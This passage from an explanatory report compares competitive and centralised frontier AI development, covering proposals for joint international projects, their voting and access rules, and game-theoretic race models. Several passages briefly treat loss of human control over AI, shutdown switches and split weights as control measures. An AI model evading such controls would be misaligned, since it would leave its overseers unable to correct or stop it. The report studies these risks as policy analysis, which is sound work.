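# Competitive versus Centralised Development of Frontier Language Models

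## What competitive and centralised development mean

A frontier language model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of December 2026, rival companies build these models, and the leading companies are in the United States and China. Economists and AI policy researchers call this competitive development. Some researchers and governments have proposed that several countries jointly own and oversee one project to build the most capable model, either in place of the companies or alongside them. Centralised development is the broader term for any arrangement in which a single project builds the frontier model for a country, a group of countries or the world.

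### What goes into a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developers then refine the model in further stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation while the model produces an answer, and less from making models larger.

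The computation runs on specialised chips in data centres. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The chips use so much electricity that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes the energy used as a measurable fraction of world demand. Most training text is public. The expensive data comes from experts who label and annotate examples, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies usually keep this data private. The remaining input is researchers, and money does not always secure them. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, despite having plenty of chips and data.

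Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The basic economic argument for a joint project is that developers who pool their resources pay the large fixed cost of training once, instead of each paying it separately.

"Frontier" is a relative term, so lawmakers have had to define it precisely. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53, a state law of September 2025, applies to models designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later modifications. A fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that one year's frontier models are outdated and widely available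 the next. The relative sense is more useful for comparing competitive and centralised development, because a joint project could exceed California's threshold and still be behind every leading company.

### Who builds them

The contest at the very top is largely among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also names xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as American model makers, along with a much longer list of Chinese ones. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, as well as large technology groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. Some are unlikely entrants, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

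The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Many Chinese developers publish theirs, a practice known as open weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. These models trail the frontier by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, since the gap grows by a day each day until a successor appears. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 on. Both figures compare publicly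 available models. The laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the real lag is longer.

To centralise development, an American national project would have to absorb or overtake three leading companies. A rule meant to bind every developer would also have to cover the dozens in China, which according to Gul compete as hard with one another as with anyone abroad.

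### The range of arrangements

At one end of the range, many companies compete and each sets its own pace within ordinary law. That is roughly the position today.

One step away from this, the companies remain, but a common rule limits the speed or risk of development for all of them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) loosely resembles such a rule because it covers several rivals, but its stated purpose is transparency, and one American state cannot bind the world's developers. In July 2026, over 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that it asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary. The statement does not ask for a slowdown now.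 Somebody must set a common rule and check compliance, but the companies do not have to share a model. Ho and colleagues assign these functions to separate international bodies, with one setting safety standards and perhaps monitoring compliance, and another developing or distributing frontier AI.

Under a national project, one organisation builds the frontier model for a single country. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs. But the state need not own the organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) sketches a version in which governments help one publicly traded company, open to investors worldwide, pull ahead of its competitors. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do.) The number of developers is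 therefore a separate question from who owns them. Bostrom also notes that a project owned by the United States alone would leave out about 95.8 per cent of the world's population. Such a project could end the rivalry between American companies but leave the rivalry between countries unchanged, or make it worse.

An allied project spreads ownership over several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the term only to projects that the participating governments both sponsor and meaningfully oversee, which is a fairly demanding standard. The most commonly cited precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network with its member countries as shareholders.

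The most centralised option is a single project for the whole world, perhaps under the United Nations. Forethought considers this more legitimate than an allied project and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council.

Founding a joint laboratory does not by itself make development more centralised. If the laboratory works below the frontier while the companies carry on, it only adds a competitor. BigScience, a research collaboration, produced an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer, and the commercial developers went on as before. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would reach the frontier, but it would still add a rival, since its purpose is to give those countries an alternative to American and Chinese models. Bostrom similarly argues that a "CERN for AGI" would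 not eliminate competing companies or remove the incentive for powerful states to run their own projects, and he doubts that any version feasible at present would be large enough to take a commanding lead. Intelsat itself had a Soviet rival, Intersputnik.

A joint project becomes a monopoly only if other developers agree to stop or are forced to. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that most proposals for managing risk through an international project require all frontier development to happen inside it. These proposals combine a shared laboratory with a ban on rivals, and the ban might account for much of any gain in safety. An argument for the two measures together is therefore weak support for a shared laboratory on its own.

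### The four outcomes

Competitive and centralised development can differ in scale, access, specialisation and safety. Scale is the size of the largest model an arrangement produces, measured in training compute, and the capability that results from that compute.

Access concerns who can use the model, at what price and on what terms, and how far they can inspect or change it. Ho and colleagues warn that private firms may charge more than many people can afford, and may withhold deeper access to prevent imitation. Abecassis and colleagues worry more about whole countries, which could lose a service they depend on if a foreign provider restricts it.

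Specialisation is how closely models fit particular languages, places and tasks. It is unclear whether competitive or centralised development should do better at this. Gul expects Chinese companies to overtake American ones, each in a different speciality, as ByteDance has done in video, which is an argument for having many developers. But companies build for paying customers, and Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body could build systems for languages and communities that the market serves badly.

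Safety means how well an arrangement prevents serious harm from accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, also counts the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk. Including this risk weakens the safety case for centralisation, because a sole developer holds power that rivals would otherwise share.

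These outcomes can conflict. Publishing a model's weights immediately widens access, but the developer can never recall them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Forethought tentatively favours an international project. It expects a monopoly to leave more time for managing risks than regulated private enterprise would, but lists reduced innovation and abuse of power among the possible drawbacks.

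### Races, externalities and shared goods

A race is a contest in which each developer gains by arriving first and so has a reason to trade caution for speed. Two newspapers chasing the same story are in a race because whichever prints first gets the readers, so both are tempted to check fewer facts. An AI company that carries on takes the lead if its rival slows down and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. Carrying on is therefore the better choice in either case, even if both companies would prefer that both slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this structure by its standard name, a prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory can step back alone. A common rule is meant to change the choice by making each company's restraint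 conditional on everyone else's.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor therefore ignores. For example, smoke from a wood stove may drift into a neighbour's bedroom. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to advanced AI, arguing that criminals anywhere could misuse a model built in one country, and that an accident could do damage far beyond the borders of the state responsible for regulating the model.

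Races and externalities often appear together in arguments about AI, but they need different remedies. A sole developer has nobody to race against but can still impose risks on people who have no say in its decisions. Merging all American laboratories into one would end the race among them, but it would not help a person in Brazil who bears part of the risk. Sharing ownership with more countries addresses the externality, at least if the new members have enough votes to affect decisions. How many developers there are and how broadly control over them is shared are therefore separate questions.

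A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be stopped from using. A club good, such as a members' swimming pool, can also be shared, but its owner can exclude outsiders. Only so many people can share it before it gets crowded.

A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers and answers requests over the internet, is a club good because one customer's question does not use up the model, and the company can refuse service to anyone without an account or a subscription. It can still become crowded, since each answer briefly occupies chips, and companies ration use when demand is high. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, tried to measure exclusion by scoring five model families from 0 to 1 on how freely people can access them, based on licence, form of access and price. ChatGPT,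 Claude and Gemini, all hosted, received 0.30 each, while the open-weight families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, received 0.75 and 1.00. The ordering is persuasive, though the exact values depend on the scoring rules. Their score for crowding is less persuasive because it can count downloads as a load on the model, even though one person's download does not reduce what is available to others.

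Published weights are close to a public good. Copying them leaves the original intact, and once copies have spread, the developer has no practical way to stop anyone from using them. But some licences restrict use, as Llama's does for most military purposes, and running the weights requires chips, which are an ordinary private good. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) stress in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that deploying open models still takes substantial resources, which only a few actors can currently provide.

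Bengio uses the phrase "global public good" in a different sense, to describe how he thinks governments should manage the most powerful AI. A shared international project could follow his advice and still keep its model's weights private. In the economist's sense, the model would then be a club good with a very large membership.

### Evidence about an untried arrangement

No shared international frontier model exists. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either. Companies still run the frontier efforts in December 2026. All evidence about how a shared project would perform is therefore indirect.

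Formal theory is used to work out what developers would do if they had certain aims and faced certain payoffs. It can show that an argument is coherent and which quantities decide the result, but not that real companies and governments fit the assumptions. Experiments record what people choose in a simplified version of the situation, usually with far less at stake than a government would have. Surveys show what experts expect and what the public says it would accept, but these answers may change once a project has a budget and a host country. Observation of today's developers provides the most direct evidence on competition, but it cannot show how the same researchers would have worked in a joint project that was never founded.

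Past joint projects and treaties involved disputes and broken promises that a theoretical model may leave out. During the Second World War the United States agreed in writing to continue full atomic cooperation with Britain after the war, but in 1946, with the bomb built, Congress cut Britain off. Bostrom cites the case as a warning to any country that would rely on an American promise to share AGI. It shows that a partner can break an agreement once the project has succeeded. It is harder to judge how likely a partner in an AI project would be to do so, because a secret weapons programme differs in many ways from a language model that companies sell to the public.

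## Designs for a shared international project

The strongest partner in a shared AI project may shut the others out once the work succeeds, as happened to Britain in 1946. Designers have to decide how to guard against this, as well as who belongs, who pays, who votes, who gets the model and whether anyone may build a rival.

The early detailed proposals date from 2023. Ho and colleagues described a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that the market serves badly. Three months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one secure laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, preferred a partnership between the United States, its allies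 and the leading Western companies. In 2025, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a partnership of mid-sized economies they call "bridge powers", which have strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone.

The most specific design is "Intelsat for AGI", a Forethought research note that the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026. It includes shareholdings, voting rules and a draft treaty. MacAskill expects many of these specifics to be wrong, but readers can use them to check how the plan would work.

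| Design | Members | Money | Votes | Access | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Broad coalition | States, aid programmes, industry | No formula | Underserved countries first | May continue |
| MAGIC | Open to all states | Member states | No formula | Benefits for all signatories | Illegal above a compute limit |
| US-led allied partnership | US, allies, companies | Governments and investors | US decides | Members, through a central service or licensed operators | Lose priority for the best chips |
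| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Cash and contributions in kind | No formula | Members, probably under licence | May continue |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Shareholders | By shareholding | Members and cooperating outsiders | Need the project's permission |

### Members

A ban on rival projects works better the more countries sign it, so Hausenloy and colleagues want every state to be able to join, with the United States and China as possible sponsors. But a laboratory with staff from many countries would struggle to keep secrets. As a compromise, they propose opening the ban to all states while restricting who takes part in the most sensitive research. Many signatories would therefore give up advanced AI development without access to that research, in return for only the economic benefits and the reduction in risk.

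Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, because the danger of espionage is too great. The members of his project would be liberal democracies, including Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. MacAskill also starts with a small group, made up of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join later, so Taiwan would have no founder's vote even though TSMC's best factories are there. MacAskill concedes that the group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions.

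The bridge powers' partnership leaves out both the United States and China. Belfield had considered a similar project as a threat American allies could make if the United States refused to include them. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Abecassis and colleagues make such a partnership their first choice, but they concede in a note that adequate computing power means American-made chips in practice. The United States could therefore hold the project back even though it would not be a member.

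### Money

The Frontier AI Collaborative might be the cheapest of these projects, since it could buy access from existing companies, which would still do most of the development. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, an international partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries and promises manufacturers a market in advance.

Belfield's partnership would build its own computing clusters. Several governments would borrow to fund it, which spreads the debt, and companies would invest because they expect a return. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars. The latest chips generally have buyers before they reach the market, so the partnership would commit to buying the next generation in advance. It would train one model as a pilot and decide every year or two whether to pay for a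 larger cluster, which would let members limit their losses. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay different amounts for different levels of access. He acknowledges that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

MacAskill wants training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders invest in proportion to their shares, so the United States would pay at least $520 billion towards that run, and the other eight founders at least $150 billion between them. Cooperating countries outside the project receive their shares as a benefit, and the investors would presumably have to pay for those too.

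Abecassis and colleagues project much lower costs of $6.6 billion for the leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for the leading cluster, though they warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable. The two forecasts are for slightly different years, but that hardly explains a gap of more than a hundredfold. The gap matters because a group of mid-sized countries could raise $6.6 billion without great difficulty, but could not raise a trillion.

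Members can also contribute researchers. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. The partnership could count on fewer than that, because the figure includes Europeans and Canadians who already work for American companies, and some of them will not want to move home.

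### Votes

Three of the five designs have no voting formula. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, and Abecassis and colleagues ask for member oversight that leaves managers independent enough to act quickly. Both approaches are reasonable, but the hard part is deciding whose position prevails when members disagree.

Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, by one vote per country, or by votes that depend partly on contributions, as at the World Bank. All three could produce deadlock or leave the United States in a minority, so he expects the American government to insist on making the decisions itself. Allies could object and threaten to leave. That threat is probably strongest at the start, when the project still needs their money and chip-making equipment. It is weaker once the model exists, because the clusters would be in the United States, protected by American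 security agencies, and a country that left would take very little with it.

Under MacAskill's proposal, countries vote in proportion to their shares. The United States holds 52 per cent and the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models outside the project. The last 23 per cent is for sale to other members, including companies and individuals, but only countries may vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as the model's goals, its deployment and the release of its weights, need two-thirds of the vote and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

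Whether the United States can reach two-thirds alone depends on how the project treats shares that carry no vote. Suppose they drop out of the count. If *c* is the percentage of shares in the hands of companies and individuals, the American share of the vote is

52 / (100 − *c*).

If companies hold the full 23 per cent, the United States has 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5 per cent, and passes the two-thirds test on its own. The margin is thin, since *c* has to be at least 22. If other countries buy slightly more than one of the 23 points, the United States falls below two-thirds. But the project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares also carry no vote, the United States starts with 67.5 per cent and keeps its two-thirds until other countries buy that much.

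The rule can also mean that companies' shares still count towards the total but nobody votes them. The United States then remains at 52 per cent and needs almost 15 points more. The votes of all eight other founders would bring it to 67 per cent, a third of a point above the threshold. If a founder with more than a third of a point refuses, the United States needs votes from countries that are not founders.

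Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board of governors. Among the countries that rely on free shares, only India and China would come close to that threshold. If only the governors vote, the 10 per cent for countries in good standing could go uncounted too. If companies also owned the whole 23 per cent, the United States would then hold 52/67 of the vote, or 77.6 per cent.

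The need for the founders' consent is therefore the main restraint on the United States. Six of the nine have to agree, so the United States needs five partners, and any four founders can stop it. The other four Five Eyes countries could block it together, and so could the four chip-making countries. The United States can also block any major decision, because the others never have more than 48 per cent.

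The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits the consent test. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty itself, need only two-thirds of the vote. If non-voting shares don't count toward the total and companies buy all of them, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone. The omission may be an oversight in a plain-English draft, but it removes the plan's main legal protection for the smaller founders.

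MacAskill adds physical protections in case the United States ignores a vote. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of two-thirds. The United States could try to disable the switches on its own territory, so splitting the weights would probably protect the partners better, provided that no complete copy existed elsewhere.

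### Access to the model

Members of a joint project can own a model together without each receiving a copy. MAGIC would at first share scientific results, such as medical discoveries, from systems built for narrow tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that giving such results to one more country costs little or nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if the laboratory could show that they were safe. The laboratory would screen its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a technique that makes small models more capable might make the largest ones dangerous.

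Belfield describes two ways the project could distribute its model. It could host the model centrally, which would keep the weights in one place. Or it could send the weights to a licensed operator in each country, who could adapt the model to local needs and run it faster for local users. He compares the second method to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would have to check that operators did not copy the model or train it for dangerous uses.

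Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founding members, but assume for illustration that the partnership would license its models to local companies, which would get cheap, guaranteed access and build products on them. They argue against relying on open-weight models instead, partly because governments may block the release of the most capable ones. In their table of alternatives, they put open models more than six months behind the frontier, but elsewhere in the memo they mention a lag of only three months. Raschka's measurement for December 2026 is close to three months. With a gap that small, the case for a new laboratory depends more on the fear of future restrictions than on the current quality of open models.

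In Intelsat for AGI, non-member countries in good standing can buy limited access to the model and trade in products that it helps to make. Members get these benefits plus influence, a share of the profits proportional to their investment, and permission to buy advanced chips. Non-members that break the training limit lose all AI-related trade, so access also serves to enforce the limit.

Ho and colleagues doubt that distribution would help the poorest countries much, because many also lack infrastructure, training and local businesses that could use the technology. They also warn that the models most useful to members are likely to be the easiest to misuse, so under every design discussed here, members would have to choose between sharing widely and keeping control. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept common rules.

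### Rival projects

MAGIC has the strictest ban. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments prohibit other training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit would have ruled out a model already on sale. Cloud companies would refuse to run anything above the limit, and member states would check one another's compliance. Export controls and a registry of chips would follow. The threshold would need to fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, combines a global limit on computing power with a role for the consortium in stopping illegal developers. A laboratory with that role would be helping to police its own competitors, so it would have an interest in a strict reading of the rules.

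MacAskill's limit is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets a member train a model above the limit if the project approves and can verify that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. A company could then keep building large models for other purposes, but it would need permission from the project, which would be its competitor.

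Belfield wants to avoid a ban. If his pilot succeeds, chip makers would sell their newest products first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could join it, build on its models, or train smaller ones on previous-generation chips. This might need less new law than a ban, and governments could introduce it gradually. For a company that wanted to stay at the frontier alone, the effect would be much the same as a ban. The plan also works only on developers who depend on those chips, and China has a strong reason to make its own.

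The Frontier AI Collaborative and the bridge powers' partnership would not restrict rivals. Ho and colleagues speculate that a strong neutral coalition might still make a race less intense, because falling behind would matter less to a country that could rely on the coalition's model. This idea is untested, and it would require the coalition's model to be nearly as good as the best one.

### How the designers rate an allied project

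Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. For example, an allied project might be only slightly safer than a national one but far harder to establish.

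Some of the high rankings are also hard to reconcile with his account of who decides. Belfield thinks that several decision-makers would make the project safer and harder to misuse, yet he expects the American government to have the final say. He replies that allies would at least know what was happening. A government that must explain its plans to partners has to produce evidence and would find it harder to prepare a secret attack. This would restrain the American government, though less than giving its allies a vote would.

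MacAskill's table compares an international project with a purely American one, regulated private companies and a project under the United Nations. He lists several advantages over the American project, including more constraints on any one country, greater legitimacy, a formal agreement to share benefits and possibly a larger lead over competitors. The drawbacks are bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. Bureaucracy is a serious problem because the project might fall behind or make an incompetent decision that loses control of the AI. He expects government involvement to make the international project more secure than private companies.

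MacAskill and Belfield agree that an allied project would probably keep secrets better than a company and worse than a single government. They think more partners can increase the project's lead by bringing money, chips and skilled people, though MacAskill recognises that they could also slow it down. Neither table shows which effect would be larger.

Whether the United States would agree is also uncertain. The incentives MacAskill proposes include shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or close their markets to American AI. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely at present. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself extremely quickly, but he thinks American leaders probably will not believe this.

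### Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI"

European governments have gone further than any others in funding a joint laboratory, though with much less money than early plans suggested. In 2024, Belfield cited a report that the European Commission was considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, explicitly modelled on CERN. Part of Europe's effort has since gone into computing infrastructure, and in July 2026 the EU opened a €30 billion call for up to seven large AI data centres, or "gigafactories". According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion of this was committed, and the chips would be American. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, which now looks optimistic.

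On December 2, 2026, European leaders launched a joint laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as its initiators. The laboratory will be a non-profit and practise open science. Its first phase is to have more than €1 billion. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year over the same period.

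That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or slightly less than half of the 24,000 in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer. This is generous for academic research but small for a frontier developer. The launch also came before the legal preparations were complete. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium that is to be the project's legal body, so December 2 marked a political commitment, not the start of researchers' work.

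EFAI's stated purpose is research too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. It does not aim to build a European rival to the leading language models, and a heading in the Élysée release describes its work as "Beyond Large Language Models". Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news report, gives models of the physical world as an example of the new architectures EFAI will study. This seems a sensible use of a limited budget, because a new approach might let Europe compete without matching American spending, as Abecassis and colleagues also hope. But EFAI's success would provide little evidence about whether several governments can jointly build a frontier language model, because EFAI is not trying to build one.

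### Keeping the companies

Bostrom's Open Global Investment would share ownership through a publicly traded developer instead of an intergovernmental laboratory. The host government would regulate the developer, investors would fund it, and customers would get access on commercial terms. Rival developers could continue their own work. Much of what the plan needs already exists, including stock exchanges, company law and protection for foreign shareholders. This is a considerable advantage if AGI is only a few years away, since governments might need that long just to negotiate a treaty.

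The weakness is that a country could own part of the company only if it or its citizens had money to invest, so poor countries would own little. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their property once the company became strategically important. Intelsat for AGI addresses the first problem by giving some shares away, and tries to address the second with vetoes and divided weights, though these protections also make its proposed project harder to set up.

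Plan A, in the AI 2040 proposal, keeps many more developers, with dozens of companies carrying out research slowly and in public. Without a joint owner or common budget, governments would not have to agree on shareholdings or choose a host country. They would have to agree on the pace and detect any company that exceeded it. Public research could help with detection by showing outsiders what normal progress looked like, but it would also let a company or country that cheated use everyone else's results. Plan A would preserve a variety of approaches that a single laboratory might lose, but it depends more heavily on monitoring because there are dozens of companies to watch.

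Some critics object that a "CERN for AI" distracts from regulation. Ministers have limited time and money, and a new laboratory is more attractive to announce than a set of inspections. People continue to use the companies' models whatever the laboratory does. The objection is strongest against EFAI, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the bridge powers' partnership, which would not themselves bind existing developers. Ho and colleagues raise a related concern that a joint laboratory solely for safety research might draw safety specialists away from the companies whose models most need their attention.

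This objection has less force against Belfield, who presents his partnership alongside domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement on chips, and thinks the whole arrangement could take years or decades to build. MAGIC cannot work without regulation, because the ban is central to the plan. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave others to work out the laws needed to enforce it, and suggest that a small group of countries could begin with national bans. Those countries would need rules and inspectors in place before the shared laboratory could become the only one.

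## Mathematical models of racing and joint control

A ban on rival laboratories makes sense only if rivalry pushes developers to go faster, or take less care, than they otherwise would. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to work out when rivalry has this effect. They assign a few developers a set of choices and a payoff for each result, then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. If two companies deciding whether to stop development face a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is for both to carry on.

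### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

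A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to solve has two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The teams are in identical positions, so in equilibrium both choose the same *s*. Now suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *dse*/µ. But it was going to win half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely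 by *d*, which costs it *d*/2. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ / (2*e*).

If µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2 in the formula, because a team that expects to win less often loses less by being careless. Five teams would each choose a safety level of one fifth, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With two teams, the risk falls to zero if the enmity is halved or if µ is doubled, which makes skill count for more and corner-cutting for less.

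Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Teams | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities raises the risk because teams learn when neglecting safety will give them an advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader also takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

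More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge, or at least to build trust through joint projects and shared discoveries. The advice to merge follows almost directly from their assumptions. A team without rivals gains nothing by cutting corners, so it chooses complete safety, which in the model eliminates any chance of disaster. Real developers cannot be certain of avoiding disaster, however many precautions they take. The model explains why a race erodes precautions, but it omits the risks of a merged project.

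### What rivals know about each other

In the original model, the competitor with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. When *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

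Adding luck to the model changes the conclusion about information. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below 6, and more dangerous above that. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the weaker one has little to gain from carelessness. If they learn they are close, they may take far less care over safety, but this is worth doing only if a small advantage is likely to settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in the early, uncertain stages of research, so openness would help most then and could do harm near the end.

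They illustrate the argument with historical cases. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles. By 1961 it had built 40, while the Soviet Union had only four. This fits the claim that secrecy can lead a state to take more risks when it thinks it is losing. But they picked one case for each of four combinations of gap and information, so the cases do not test the model.

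A large lead makes a race less intense only if the rival knows about it, and the rival's hostility also matters. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. On this reasoning, MacAskill's project would gain from showing outsiders how far ahead it was, if the lead was large.

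Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's carelessness cause a disaster, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that only the winner could cause one. This brings the model closer to AI, where several companies now run powerful models at once. The change makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other. A state that takes precautions bears all of the lost speed, but its rival shares the benefit. This externality makes both states less careful.

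### The number of competitors

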